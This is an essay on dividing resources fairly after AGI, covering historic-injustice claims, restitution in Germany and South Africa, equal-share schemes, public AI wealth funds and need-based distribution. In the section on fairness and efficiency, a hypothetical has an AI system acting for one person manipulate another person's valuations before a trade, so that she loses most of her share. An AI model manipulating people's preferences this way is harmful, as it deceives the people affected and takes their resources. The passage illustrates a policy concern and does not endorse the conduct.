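Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, accepts the waterhole example but argues that it shows only that supersession is possible in limited circumstances, and that it isn't clear that Australia's colonisation meets them.

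Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, distinguishes between returning what was taken and making up for the harm. The Fs may need to stay at the waterhole, but they could still owe the Gs an apology and payment for the years when they had no right to be there. Harrison thinks changed circumstances can cancel the duty to return what was taken, but rarely the duty to make up for the harm. Waldron has since accepted that supersession comes in degrees and doesn't cancel the duty to compensate for the original wrong, which removes much of the disagreement.

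### Whether AGI would cancel old claims

AGI would be a large change, and its suddenness wouldn't disqualify it, since the drought was sudden too. But the drought matters because it makes water scarce. The Fs can stay because they would die if they left, and they can't pay much if they have barely enough to live on. AGI would presumably reduce scarcity. If everyone could live well anywhere, returning land would threaten nobody's survival, and the descendants of those who took it could easily afford to pay. So AGI could revive claims to land or compensation that had been suspended because of scarcity.

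Another part of Waldron's argument does support a fresh start. He thinks that people who live side by side should share what is around them as though they were a new community, however they got there. A founding is close to that situation. But the argument applies to present owners too. Even if nobody had invaded, the Gs would have to share their waterhole after the drought. If AGI changes circumstances enough to cancel a claim from 1900, it probably changes them enough to cancel a deed from 2020 as well. A founding body can't consistently use the argument to dismiss old grievances while confirming the holdings those grievances are about.

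The founding may also be the last good chance to repair past injustice. People whose families were robbed could no longer catch up by working or press for compensation by striking, and the first division might be permanent. To leave time for claims, the founders could hold back a small reserve, say 2 percent of resources for fifty years, and then divide whatever remained of it equally.

### Which wrongs, and whose claims

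Land theft is the easiest wrong to repair because land has boundaries and often a recorded owner. Families enslaved for generations lost wages, schooling and freedom, which no registry lists. If the founders repaired only property losses, they would mainly help people whose ancestors owned property.

Any starting date for counting past wrongs will exclude some victims. An earlier date covers more wrongs, but the evidence is worse, and eventually several groups have been wronged over the same land. In a special issue summarised in *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, Daniel Loewe argues that the legitimate expectations of present citizens should come before old claims to territory. His argument is more persuasive for someone's home than for a company's unused land.

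The direct victims of older wrongs are dead, so somebody has to inherit their claims. But the theft of a farm changes where people live and whom they marry. Without it, today's descendants would probably never have been born, so it is hard to say that it made them worse off. David Heyd argues in the same issue that treating the claim as belonging to a group doesn't avoid this problem. A common reply is that the claim works like a debt. The thief's failure to repay the first victim left the victim's children poorer after they were born, and the same happened to the grandchildren.

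Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, would base people's claim to redress on having been wronged, whether or not they are worse off. If a man sneaks into a house and sleeps in the owner's bed, and the owner never finds out, he has wronged the owner without harming anybody. This view could justify an apology from a government that still denies what it did. But Lambrecht sets aside how much redress people should get, which a founding body would have to decide.

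Anyone correcting past injustice would also have to decide what to compare the present with. Nozick's test compares it with what would have happened without the injustice, and Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, asks why only one injustice should be removed. Suppose a family bought a farm from a thief and then had it stolen from them. They would still own the farm if the second theft hadn't happened, but would never have owned it if neither had.

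### A farm stolen in 1900

The size of a past loss depends on what would have happened without the theft, which nobody can know. Suppose someone stole a farm worth 1,000 in 1900. If its value had grown by 3 percent a year, the loss would be about 41,000 in 2026. At 5 percent, it would be about 468,000. If the family would have kept the farm and spent all the income, the loss might still be only 1,000.

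Paying every such claim in full may even be impossible. Suppose thieves took a tenth of the world's wealth in 1900, and total wealth then grew by 3 percent a year. If the victims' claims grew by 5 percent a year, they would now equal about 113 percent of the world's wealth.

Now suppose a founding body has 1 million units to divide among 100 people, 20 of whom are heirs to the farm. It could settle their claim in several ways:

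- **Full restitution:** The heirs receive the whole loss, and everyone then shares the rest equally.
- **Capped compensation:** This works the same way, but the heirs' compensation can't exceed 2 percent of the total.
- **Extra share:** Each heir gets a quarter more than other people.
- **Clean slate:** Everyone gets the same.

| Rule | Each heir | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Full restitution at 3% | 11,640 | 9,590 |
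| Full restitution at 5% | 28,720 | 5,320 |
| Capped compensation | 10,800 | 9,800 |
| Extra share | 11,905 | 9,524 |
| Clean slate | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Full restitution leaves the heirs with either a fifth more than everyone else or more than five times as much, depending on the interest rate assumed. A cap avoids this, but it can treat a large theft like a much smaller one. The extra share doesn't require anyone to value the farm, so it suits wrongs like slavery, where a whole group suffered and the records are poor. But somebody has to decide who belongs to the group, and some members will have lost far more than others.

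In all these cases the money comes from a common pool. Harrison would count this as compensation but not reparation, which has to come from the wrongdoer. A founding body could instead take the payment from the shares of the thief's heirs, but the heirs are as innocent as anyone else and may have inherited nothing from the theft.

If AGI increased the pool to 1 billion units, even the 468,000 would be less than 0.05 percent of it, so the founders could pay the debt in full with little effect on anyone else's share. The heirs might object that their land would have risen in value along with everything else, in which case they are owed a share of the total rather than a fixed sum. New Zealand has dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Its 1998 settlement with Ngāi Tahu was worth NZ$170 million, but it also entitles the tribe to further payments that keep its share at about 16 percent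 of the value of all such settlements once their total passes a set threshold.

### When equal shares repair the wrong

If the founders pooled everything and divided it equally, the heirs of people who were wronged would no longer be poorer than others. This would repair their material loss if everyone would have had roughly equal shares without past injustice. That is a reasonable guess, since nobody can reconstruct what would have happened. The founders also wouldn't have to decide which of thousands of wrongs to undo first.

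Dividing only the new resources equally can still make people's wealth nearly equal. Suppose the heirs of people who were wronged have 100 units each and everyone else has 500, and then each person receives another 10,000. The others go from having five times as much as the heirs to having about 4 percent more. But if they keep scarce land or control of AI systems, they could still have much more power.

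Equal shares don't help people who want a particular place back, such as a cemetery or a sacred mountain, because nothing on an asteroid is equivalent to it. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that communities that lost land in what is now South Africa's Kruger National Park negotiated for more than a decade before the government recognised their economic and heritage rights to it. Extra income also wouldn't restore a people's self-government.

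Giving each person a share also leaves out those who were killed or never born. If a massacre and its aftermath left a people with a tenth of the members it would otherwise have had, the group would receive only a tenth as many shares. Starting afresh would mean treating that reduced size as natural.

### Restitution in Germany and South Africa

After reunification in 1990, Germany chose to return property in the former East where possible and otherwise pay compensation. The law covered property that the Nazis had taken from people they persecuted, as well as property that the East German government seized later. Former owners and their heirs filed more than two million claims to real estate. Officials decided most of them within about ten years and returned the property in roughly a fifth of cases.

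The law protected many East Germans who had bought their homes in good faith. Investors could take over disputed sites if they promised jobs or housing, and the claimant then received money. Germany mostly calculated compensation for land and buildings by multiplying 1935 tax values by a fixed number between 3 and 20, so it never had to choose an interest rate. It also reduced large payments steeply. The government refused to return what the Soviet occupiers had seized between 1945 and 1949, saying that Moscow had made this a condition of reunification.

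South Africa's land restitution programme has run since 1995. It covers people who lost land through racial discrimination after the Natives Land Act of 1913, so it leaves out most of the colonial conquest. People lodged more than 63,000 claims by the 1998 deadline, and officials later split some, bringing the total to nearly 80,000 by 2007 (GroundUp, *28 years later, thousands of land claims are still outstanding*, 2026).

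By the end of 2025, South Africa's government had settled 83,721 land restitution claims, benefiting more than 2.3 million people, according to SAnews' *Government's Restitution Programme makes progress* (2026). It had restored about 3.9 million hectares, roughly 3 percent of the country. The land cost around R27 billion, and the government spent another R27.6 billion on cash compensation and R5.5 billion on development grants. Together, these amounts come to about R26,000 per beneficiary, or some $1,500.

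People who settle a claim don't always get what they were promised. Families forced out of Westbank, in East London, settled theirs in 2000 and are still waiting for their houses, according to the Parliament of South Africa (2026).

More than 5,000 of the original claims remain, and GroundUp estimates that settling them will take at least another 15 years. The government usually has to buy the land from its present owners, who may dispute the claim or reject the price, and its budget has shrunk. Parliament reopened the process in 2014, but the Constitutional Court struck down the new law two years later because the public had not had enough say in it, according to SAnews' *Commission prioritises settlement of old land claims* (2016). By then people had lodged about 130,000 more claims, according to Mail & Guardian's *Mzwanele Nyhontso* (2025). At this year's target of 307 settlements, settling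 them would take over 400 years.

Germany was faster partly because the state still held much of the property and had decent land registers. A founding body could likewise give claimants unowned resources in space without evicting anyone.

South Africa has also tried to make land cheaper to acquire. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Expropriation Act in January 2025 (Patel 2026, *High Court showdown*). It lets the state take property without compensation in some circumstances. In August 2026, three judges in Cape Town heard a challenge from several groups, including the Democratic Alliance, a member of the governing coalition (Hawker 2026, *Unpacked*). The state's lawyers answered that the challengers had misread the constitution's property clause, and warned against interpreting it with a dictionary (Nemakonde 2026, *Expropriation Act*). The clause requires compensation to be "just and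 equitable", and how the owner acquired the property is one of the factors in deciding it.

Under the Act, paying nothing for land may be fair when, for example, the owner doesn't use it and holds it only in the hope that its price will rise. With a similar rule, a founding body could confirm claims to space now and still take back the unused ones later to compensate people whose claims took longer to prove.

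## Giving everyone an equal share

Equal shares could make up for many past injustices as a side effect, but the main arguments for them don't depend on history. They would apply even to people who had just met and had never wronged one another.

### Settlers on a new planet

In *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980), the legal philosopher Bruce Ackerman imagines a spaceship of settlers approaching an uninhabited planet. The planet has a single resource, which he calls manna. The settlers can divide it as finely as they like and turn it into any object, but there isn't enough for everyone to have all they want, so they need to agree on who gets what.

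Anyone who claims some manna has to give a reason when another settler asks for one. Nobody may argue that their idea of a good life is better than other people's, or that they are a better person. This excludes most arguments for a larger share. For example, a settler can't demand extra manna for a cathedral because worship matters more than surfing. "I saw it first" doesn't help unless the settler can explain why that should matter to everyone else. Someone who wants only an equal share can simply answer that they are at least as good as the others.

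Ackerman puts the burden of proof on whoever wants more than an equal share. That seems reasonable on an empty planet, but much of what a founding body divides will already have owners. Nozick had objected in 1974 to theories that treat wealth as though it fell from heaven like manna, because people make most things and have claims to them. His objection applies much more strongly to a factory than to an asteroid, which nobody made, and this is one reason to consider sharing only natural resources equally.

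People who didn't know which share would be theirs would probably choose equality too. Suppose two people divide 100 units, and each has an even chance of getting either share. A 90/10 split gives each of them 50 on average, the same as an even split, but with a risk of ending up with 10. Anyone who dislikes that risk will prefer 50 for certain. Rawls's rule, which allows inequality only when it benefits the worst-off, also requires an even split if the total is fixed. Higher pay might benefit the worst-off by leading people to produce more, but giving someone a larger share of the galaxies won't create more of them.

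Someone who doesn't mind risk would be just as happy with the 90/10 split, or with a coin toss for all 100 units, as with equal shares. A fair coin toss gives both people the same chance, so symmetry alone isn't enough to choose between equal shares and equal lottery tickets.

### An auction with clamshells

Manna makes equality easy to define because every unit is the same. Land, robots and galaxies differ, and people want them for different reasons. Dworkin deals with this in the second part of *What Is Equality?*, where he imagines shipwreck survivors who reach an uninhabited island and don't expect rescue for many years. They agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything on it.

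Dworkin proposes an envy test, under which a division isn't equal if anyone would rather have somebody else's bundle of resources. A division that passes is envy-free, but it can still be unfair. Suppose someone dividing an island's resources among shipwreck survivors trades them all for plovers' eggs and old claret, then gives everyone identical bundles. Nobody envies anyone, but a survivor who hates eggs and claret can fairly complain that a different selection would have suited them better. A founding body could make the same mistake by giving everyone an equal amount of computing power, which would suit people who want to live in simulations better than people who want a farm.

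Dworkin's solution is an auction. Every survivor gets the same number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake. The auctioneer lists everything on the island and proposes a price for each item, then raises the price if several people want the item and lowers it if nobody does. Survivors can also ask to split an item, for example by dividing a field in two. The auction ends when every item has one buyer and nobody wants to change their bids.

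The result is envy-free because everyone had the same number of clamshells and faced the same prices, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it instead. The prices also make people take account of one another, since a beach costs more when many others want it.

### Trading from equal halves

People can get a similar result by starting with identical shares and then trading. Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 units of land on Earth and 10 units of distant space to divide. Ana values each unit of land at 3 and each unit of space at 1, while Ben values land at 1 and space at 3.

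If each gets half of everything, Ana's share is worth 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20 to her, and Ben's is also worth 20 to him. They then trade land for space one-for-one until Ana has all the land and Ben has all the space. Each now values their own share at 30 and the other's at 10, so neither envies the other. The result is also efficient, meaning that no change could make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

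Equal shares don't guarantee that both people gain equally from trade. Suppose Ben instead values land at 2 and space at 1, so both of them prefer land. In a competitive market, one unit of land would then cost two units of space. Ana would sell her 5 units of space for 2.5 units of land, and the value of her share would rise from 20 to 22.5. Ben would end up with 2.5 units of land and all the space. He would value this at 15, the same as his original half. He still wouldn't envy Ana, because he would also value her 7.5 units of land at 15.

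These results depend on everyone facing the same prices and nobody being powerful enough to set them. They also depend on people knowing what they are buying and being unaffected by what others do with their shares. The last condition is doubtful for space. If Ben could use his 10 units to build weapons and threaten Ana, she would have good reason to regret the trade.

In one respect, equality would be easier to achieve after AGI. The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed in 1974 that when people work and differ in ability, there may be no division that is both efficient and envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers anyone else's position. A surgeon can share her income but can't transfer her talent, so someone may always prefer her position. If AGI left nobody able to earn anything from talent, this problem would mostly disappear.

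### Separating fairness from efficiency

A more general result, the second welfare theorem, is that people can reach any efficient outcome through a market if somebody first redistributes what they own. The usual version assumes, roughly, that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes and that production has no large economies of scale.

Suppose the values are still the original 3 and 1, and the founders want Ben to end up with all 10 units of space and 4 of the 10 units of land. They could start Ana with 3 units of land and 1 of space, and give Ben the rest. At a price of three units of land for one of space, Ana sells her space to Ben, which gives the intended result. The theorem suggests that a founding body can choose whatever starting shares it considers fair, equal or not, and leave the rest to trade.

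Perrier argued in June 2026 that this separation of fairness from efficiency may fail after AGI. An AI system might have several conflicting sets of preferences, rewrite them, copy itself, or change what other people want. Perrier lists seven conditions that the standard argument would then need:

1. There are prices that support the chosen outcome.
2. Institutions have settled which people and AI systems count.
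3. The law directly protects any right that no amount of goods could replace.
4. If an AI system wants different things in different contexts, a stable rule determines which preferences count.
5. Nobody manipulates other people's preferences after they receive their shares and before they trade.
6. If AI systems can modify, copy or merge themselves in ways that affect the outcome, prices or rules take account of this.
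7. Institutions can detect a result that only looks like the one they intended.

The third condition might apply to a right not to have one's mind altered. If no payment could make up for losing that right, the founders can't just give people more money and expect them to buy protection.

Suppose that in the original example, an AI system working for Ben manipulates Ana after they receive their equal halves but before they trade. It persuades her that space is worth six times as much as land, so she gladly gives Ben all 5 of her units of land for 1 unit of space. By the values they started with, Ben's share rises from 20 to 22, while Ana's falls from 20 to 6. The envy test wouldn't detect this, because Ana now prefers her 6 units of space to everything Ben has.

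Perrier's conditions apply to the standard proof that suitable prices exist, so a founding body might find another way to its preferred outcome. The first condition may also be easier to meet in a very large population, where the effects of individual all-or-nothing choices average out. But giving everyone an equal share wouldn't by itself settle who counts as "everyone" or prevent manipulation.

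### Paying for what everyone values a little

Spreading resources widely could also help people pay for things they value for moral reasons, such as reducing poverty in distant countries. The economist Milton Friedman pointed out in 1962 that someone who is distressed by poverty benefits when it falls, no matter who pays, so people might be willing to contribute only if everyone else does. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* extends this argument to the far future.

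Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the civilisations, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. If they act separately, they will all choose simulations. But if they all agree to build civilisations, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, so they are all a thousand times better off by their own standards.

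The argument depends on having enough owners. In Forethought's second example, 10 billion people have $10,000 each and value a dollar spent on their own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. If everyone contributes together, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, so giving is worth twice as much to them as buying simulations. They would spend $99 trillion of their $100 trillion on the shared good and the rest on basic needs. With fewer than 5 billion people contributing, they would spend nothing on it.

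The same numbers are a reason to make shares fairly equal. Suppose a government pays for the shared good with a flat tax on wealth, and people would otherwise spend that money on simulations. Someone with an average share gains twice as much as they lose, but someone with more than twice the average share loses more than they gain, and so has a reason to vote against the tax.

Everyone would still prefer to let others contribute to shared goods. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this, partly because people might edit their own minds to stop valuing a shared good and so avoid contributing to it. It therefore favours taxes that voters approve, and warns against giving people total control over their resources. If the founders divided space into equal private estates that nobody could tax, they could lose much of the benefit.

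Forethought is also very uncertain about what people will want. Today many people seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If that continued, neither equal shares nor coordination would increase the fraction. Concentrated ownership could leave more for shared goods. Suppose there were $100 trillion to divide and each person wanted only $9,000 for themselves. With equal shares, 10 billion people would use $90 trillion and leave $10 trillion, but a single owner would leave nearly all of it.

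More speculatively, people might treat their own choices as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. Even a world dictator might then contribute resources to shared goods, expecting many others to do the same, and the division of resources on Earth would matter much less for providing those goods.

People could coordinate on bad goals, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively or leaving huge regions of space empty. A nationalist who cares 100 times as much about the nation as about humanity would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. Forethought still expects coordination to do more good than harm, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

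### Needs, cruelty and growing gaps

Someone who needs expensive medical care has less of an equal share left for everything else. One reply is to pay for the care first and divide the rest equally. If 100 people have 100,000 units and one of them needs 300 for treatment, each person still gets 997. Dworkin's imaginary insurance works similarly. The envy test also supports paying for care first if it covers health as well as property, since a sick person would rather have a healthy person's money and body together. The reply is weaker when meeting such needs would take most of the total.

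Some people would also use their shares for cruelty. If one person in 10,000 wanted to create minds in order to torture them, an equal division among 8 billion people would give 800,000 torturers the means to do it. But concentrating ownership would reduce the expected amount of resources in torturers' hands only if the owners were kinder than average. If one person chosen at random owned everything, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that the owner was a torturer. Equal shares make some cruelty almost certain, but it becomes very unlikely that cruel people will control most resources. A law against torture would help under any division, and someone with only one of 8 billion equal shares would find it hard to defy.

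The most common objection is that equal shares won't stay equal. Suppose two people each start with 1,000 units that earn 5 percent a year. The first spends all the income and the second saves half. After a century, the first still has 1,000 units and the second has about 11,800. Many people would accept this gap because the second person chose to spend less, but it is harder to defend when their children inherit it.

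Dworkin himself thought it made little sense to insist on equal resources at the start and then let differences in talent decide who becomes rich. Talent would matter less without wages, but some people would still have better luck with their investments. A founding body could tax inheritances or limit resale. It could also keep the assets in a common fund and pay everyone, including newborns, the same dividend each year, so that nobody could gamble away their future payments.

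### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid residents an equal dividend from a common fund since 1982. Voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil wealth, and by September 2025 it held $83 billion (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*). More than 600,000 of the roughly 740,000 residents were due to receive the 2025 dividend. Supporters hoped regular payments would give people a reason to protect the fund.

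The dividend is still equal, but it is now much smaller than it would have been under the original formula, which tied it to the fund's investment performance. Legislators came to see that formula as unaffordable and abandoned it within the last decade, and they now set the amount during budget negotiations. In 2025 they paid $1,000 per person, while the old formula would have paid about $3,800.

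The 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation, as Sabbatini (2026) reports in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*. People received $1,200 in 2026, but $200 of that was an energy payment that the state could afford because the Iran war had raised oil prices.

Alaskans still benefited from the difference, because the fund pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). A larger dividend would leave less for things like schools. The newspaper also reports that legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. Voters evidently have some influence, though they may have less if the government doesn't need their work or taxes.

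The fund holds about $112,000 per resident, so a $1,000 dividend is less than 1 percent of each person's notional share. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but not the dividend. If each resident had owned a $112,000 account, the legislature would have had to tax or confiscate the accounts to get the money. But some people would have spent their accounts, and children born later would have needed new ones.

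### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2026 politicians and AI companies proposed similar funds for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest American AI companies and put the shares in a public fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund a year would initially give everyone in the country more than $1,000. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list that Congress provides, and the commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public.

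Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government wouldn't have paid for the shares, but the public's half would still lose value, and the dividend could shrink. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund.

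In April, OpenAI proposed something much smaller, a public wealth fund for every citizen, including people who own no investments, as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). By July, it was reportedly discussing a plan with the Trump administration under which every leading American AI developer would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund modelled on Alaska's.

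OpenAI's contribution would have been worth more than $40 billion at its $852 billion valuation, or about $125 per American. A fund paying out 5 percent a year would give each person about $6 a year from that contribution, plus whatever the other companies' shares earned. The talks were still at a "conceptual" stage and the plan might need an act of Congress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. President Trump had already shown interest in giving Americans shares in AI companies, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found in June that no legal mechanism existed for doing so.

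The government has since continued to invest in private companies. By 1 December it held stakes in 41, and Trump had raised the idea of adding the chip maker Nvidia, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. These stakes don't by themselves give citizens equal shares, since the government could spend the proceeds on anything.

A public stake could also weaken regulation. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Citizens who received dividends might have the same conflict of interest. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty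 making a profit.

Even a large stake in AI developers might not be enough in the long run if, as Growiec and colleagues expect, physical capital ends up earning nearly all income. They therefore favour universal basic capital, or a basic income that rises with capital income and that governments finance by taxing capital.

Countries without leading AI companies face a further problem, because their citizens don't benefit from income that goes to foreign owners. British MP Liam Byrne's *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) proposes a national fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the returns, but poorer countries may not be able to afford one. The fund that Sanders proposes would be worth about $20,000 for each person in the United States, but less than $900 each if shared equally among everyone on Earth.

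## Dividing according to need

An equal share does less for someone with a costly illness than for someone in good health. Founders who want to correct for this could guarantee everyone enough, or they could give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The second approach doesn't require them to decide how much is enough.

### Enough for everyone, or more for the worse off

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it matters morally whether people have enough, but that once everyone does, it makes no moral difference that some have more. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when there are only 40 units. If they divide the units equally, each person gets four and they all die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

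Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, bases a similar principle on the compassion that an impartial spectator would feel for people who are badly off. This spectator wouldn't pity a rich resident of Beverly Hills for drinking slightly worse wine than an even richer neighbour. Crisp concludes that special concern for the worse off stops at some threshold.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a view on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, with no threshold for having enough. He discusses Thomas Nagel's case of a parent choosing where to live with two children. Moving to the city would help the disabled child, while moving to the suburbs would help the healthy child more. Utilitarians would pick the suburbs, but someone who gives priority to the worse off might pick the city, without needing to ask whether either child already has enough.

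Economists often point out that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Parfit (1991), in *On giving priority to the worse off*, makes the different claim that even if two people would gain the same amount of welfare, the gain matters more if it goes to the one who has less.

On both views, harming the better off is in no way good when nobody gains. People who value equality for its own sake seem to have to say that blinding everyone who can see would be better in one respect. *Egalitarianism defended* (2003) challenges the assumption behind this objection, which is roughly that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone.

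Both views can be written as formulas. Suppose person *i* turns each unit of resources into *a* units of welfare, so reaching a floor of *T* takes *T*/*a* units. Let *C* be the cost of bringing all *n* people to the floor. If the total *S* is large enough and the founders split the rest equally:

Share of person *i* = *T*/*a* + (*S* − *C*)/*n*

Under priority weighting, the founders instead choose the shares that maximise

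f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

where w is each person's welfare and f is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly. The square root of w is a mild example, and −1/w is a stronger one.

### Three people and 120 units

Suppose there are 120 units of resources to divide among three people. The first two each get 1 unit of welfare from each unit of resources. The third has a disability and gets only 0.4.

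| Rule | Shares | Welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | 60, 60, 0 | 60, 60, 0 | 120 |
| Mild priority (sum of √w) | 50, 50, 20 | 50, 50, 8 | 108 |
| Equal shares | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 16 | 96 |
| Floor of 20, rest to the greatest total | 35, 35, 50 | 35, 35, 20 | 90 |
| Strong priority (sum of −1/w) | 33.5, 33.5, 53 | 33.5, 33.5, 21 | 88 |
| Floor of 20, rest split equally | 30, 30, 60 | 30, 30, 24 | 84 |
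| Equal welfare | 26.7, 26.7, 66.7 | 26.7, 26.7, 26.7 | 80 |

Mild priority leaves the third person with half as much welfare as equal shares do, which is odd for a rule meant to favour the worse off. It does favour them compared with maximising total welfare, which would give the third person nothing. But unlike equal shares, priority weighting takes into account how much welfare each unit of resources produces, which here works against the third person.

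If shares are equal and one unit moves from someone else to the third person, the third person gains 0.4 units of welfare and the other person loses 1. With square roots, the weight on a small gain is proportional to 1/√w. The third person has 0.4 times as much welfare as the others, so their gains count about 1.6 times as much. The weighted gain is 0.4 × 1.6, or about 0.63, which is less than the loss of 1, so the rule moves resources away from the third person. With −1/w, the weight is proportional to 1/w², so the third person's gains count 6.25 times as much. The weighted gain is then 2.5, which outweighs the loss.

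The logarithm falls between the two. Its weights are proportional to 1/w, so the gain counts for 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, and the best division gives each person 40 units. The third person gets less than an equal share under any weaker priority and more under any stronger one.

The choice of curve would matter greatly if digital minds had claims. In the earlier case, a human and a digital mind divide 1,001 units, and the digital mind gets 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit. With square roots, the human gets 1 unit and the digital mind gets 1,000. With the logarithm, each gets 500.5, and with −1/w the human gets about 970. Parfit's view doesn't determine which curve is right, so the founders would have to pick one. They would also need some way to compare welfare between very different minds.

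A floor doesn't have this problem as long as everyone can reach it. If the founders split the rest equally, any floor leaves the third person better off than equal shares would, because they need more resources than the others to reach it and so receive more in total. A floor of 5, for example, leaves them with 18, compared with about 16 under equal shares.

### Objections to floors

In *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Farrelly (2007) reports that the philosopher Paula Casal separates two claims that defenders of sufficiency make. The positive claim is that it matters that people have enough, and the negative claim is that some further requirements, such as equality, don't matter. Casal concludes that a principle of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them.

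In the example, bringing everyone to 20 takes 90 units and leaves 30. If nothing matters above the floor, the founders could give all 30 to the first person, and the other two would have no grounds for complaint. They could also pay for a road by taxing the people just above the floor and exempting the richest. Most people would object to both, so the version in the table that splits the rest equally already adds a principle of equality to the floor, much as Casal recommends.

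The threshold is also hard to defend. It seems arbitrary that a small benefit should be urgent for someone at 19.9 but have no special priority for someone at 20.1. And if there isn't enough for everyone to reach the threshold, getting as many people as possible to it can hurt those furthest below. With only 45 units, equal shares give welfare of 15, 15 and 6. Bringing the first two people to 20 leaves 5 units for the third, whose welfare falls to 2.

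*Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a compromise that gives extra weight to benefits for people below the threshold. The extra weight is larger the worse off they are, and shrinks to zero as they approach the threshold. Above the threshold, only the size of benefits and the number of people count. This removes the sudden jump, but it can leave people short of the threshold even when resources are plentiful. Suppose the weight on a gain falls linearly from 5 at zero welfare to 1 at 20. In the example, the third person's gains have to count at least 2.5 times as much as other people's to make up for the 0.4. The weight drops to 2.5 at a welfare of 12.5, so the third person gets no further than that, which is less than they would get from an equal share.

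Priority weighting without a threshold has problems too. Ord (2015) shows in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism* that it sometimes recommends an act that increases inequality, lowers total welfare, and makes everyone's prospects worse. Suppose eight people have a welfare of 100, one has 9 and one has 1. A policy would raise the worst-off person from 1 to 3 and lower the next from 9 to 6. If priority weighting ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of welfare, it recommends the policy, because √3 + √6 is about 4.2 and √1 + √9 is 4. But total welfare falls from 810 to 809, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.1886 to 0.1892. Anyone with an equal chance of being each of the ten people would expect a welfare of 80.9 instead of 81.

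Ord considers this kind of result a serious objection. In this example, though, many people would still support the policy, since it triples the welfare of the worst-off person and raises inequality only because the second-poorest falls further behind the eight at the top.

### What people choose without knowing their place

Rawls predicted that people behind a veil of ignorance would make the worst-off as well off as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested both predictions with groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Choosing Justice*, 1992).

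The students learned about four principles:

- Maximise the lowest income, or floor.
- Maximise the average income.
- Maximise the average after guaranteeing a floor, which the group sets.
- Maximise the average after limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

The students had to pass a test on these principles. In each of four practice rounds, they then chose a principle, drew an income class at random from a bag, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. In one sample problem, maximising the floor would raise the lowest class's income from $12,000 to $15,000 but lower the highest class's from $32,000 to $21,000.

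The group then discussed which principle should govern a final payment with higher stakes. If all five agreed in a secret ballot, the experimenters drew a distribution that fitted their principle. Otherwise they drew one at random.

Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 78 percent chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed floor. Ten groups chose to maximise the average without a floor, and only one chose to maximise the floor, which Rawls had predicted people would choose. All the North American groups that needed unanimity reached it. Seven groups in Poland didn't, but the experimenters there had called a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse.

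The groups agreed less about how high the floor should be. The average floor was about $10,300 to $11,300 a year at the three North American sites, slightly above the hypothetical poverty line of $10,000, but $19,700 in Poland.

These results support a floor, but they may not carry over to a world without work. The students often rejected a higher floor because they thought people would stop working, and some wanted to keep what they expected to earn. Neither reason would matter much if robots did the work. The experiment also included nobody who needed more money than others to live equally well, so the students never had to decide what to do for someone like the third person in the example.

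Other experiments suggest that how much inequality people accept depends on its cause. *Doing Rawls Justice* (Michelbach, Scott and colleagues, 2003) reviews a 1993 experiment by Gregory Mitchell and colleagues, in which participants tended to prefer equality to a higher average income when told that incomes depended overwhelmingly on luck. After AGI, incomes would depend mostly on what people happened to own at the start, so people might choose more equality than Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did.

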